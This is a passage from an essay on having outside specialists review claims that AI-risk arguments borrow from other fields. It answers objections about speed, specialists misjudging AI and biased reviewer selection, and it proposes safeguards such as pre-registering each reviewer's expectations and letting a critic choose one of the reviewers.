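Specialist review can be useful even though AI changes fast, because a review can take as little as three months and borrowed claims tend to last much longer than that. The prize and the letters in PNAS each took three months, though the mirror assessment took almost three years from Esvelt's dinner with Relman to publication. For example, Omohundro made the coherence argument in 2007, and Thornley's essay on the missing theorems came out 16 years later, in 2023. Where a decision can't wait, people can act on the unchecked claim and say that they are doing so.

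A better objection is that specialists misjudge AI. Economists who picture a slightly better chatbot will give sensible answers to the wrong question. The routine therefore asks specialists only about their own field and leaves the comparison with AI to an AI researcher. A biologist can say what selection acts on without an opinion on language models. The AI researcher can be wrong too, and on a question that needs both fields, the two may have to talk before either answers.

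Organisers may also pick reviewers who will agree with them, perhaps unintentionally, because they ask people they know. Recording each reviewer's expectations in advance makes this easier to spot. It would help even more to let a known critic of the argument choose one of the two reviewers, and to publish the names of everyone who was asked, with their permission, including those who declined. Before seeing the reviews, the organiser should also promise to publish them, and the author should have no veto. These steps don't guarantee a fair panel, but readers should at least know if the only people willing to review a claim already believe it.
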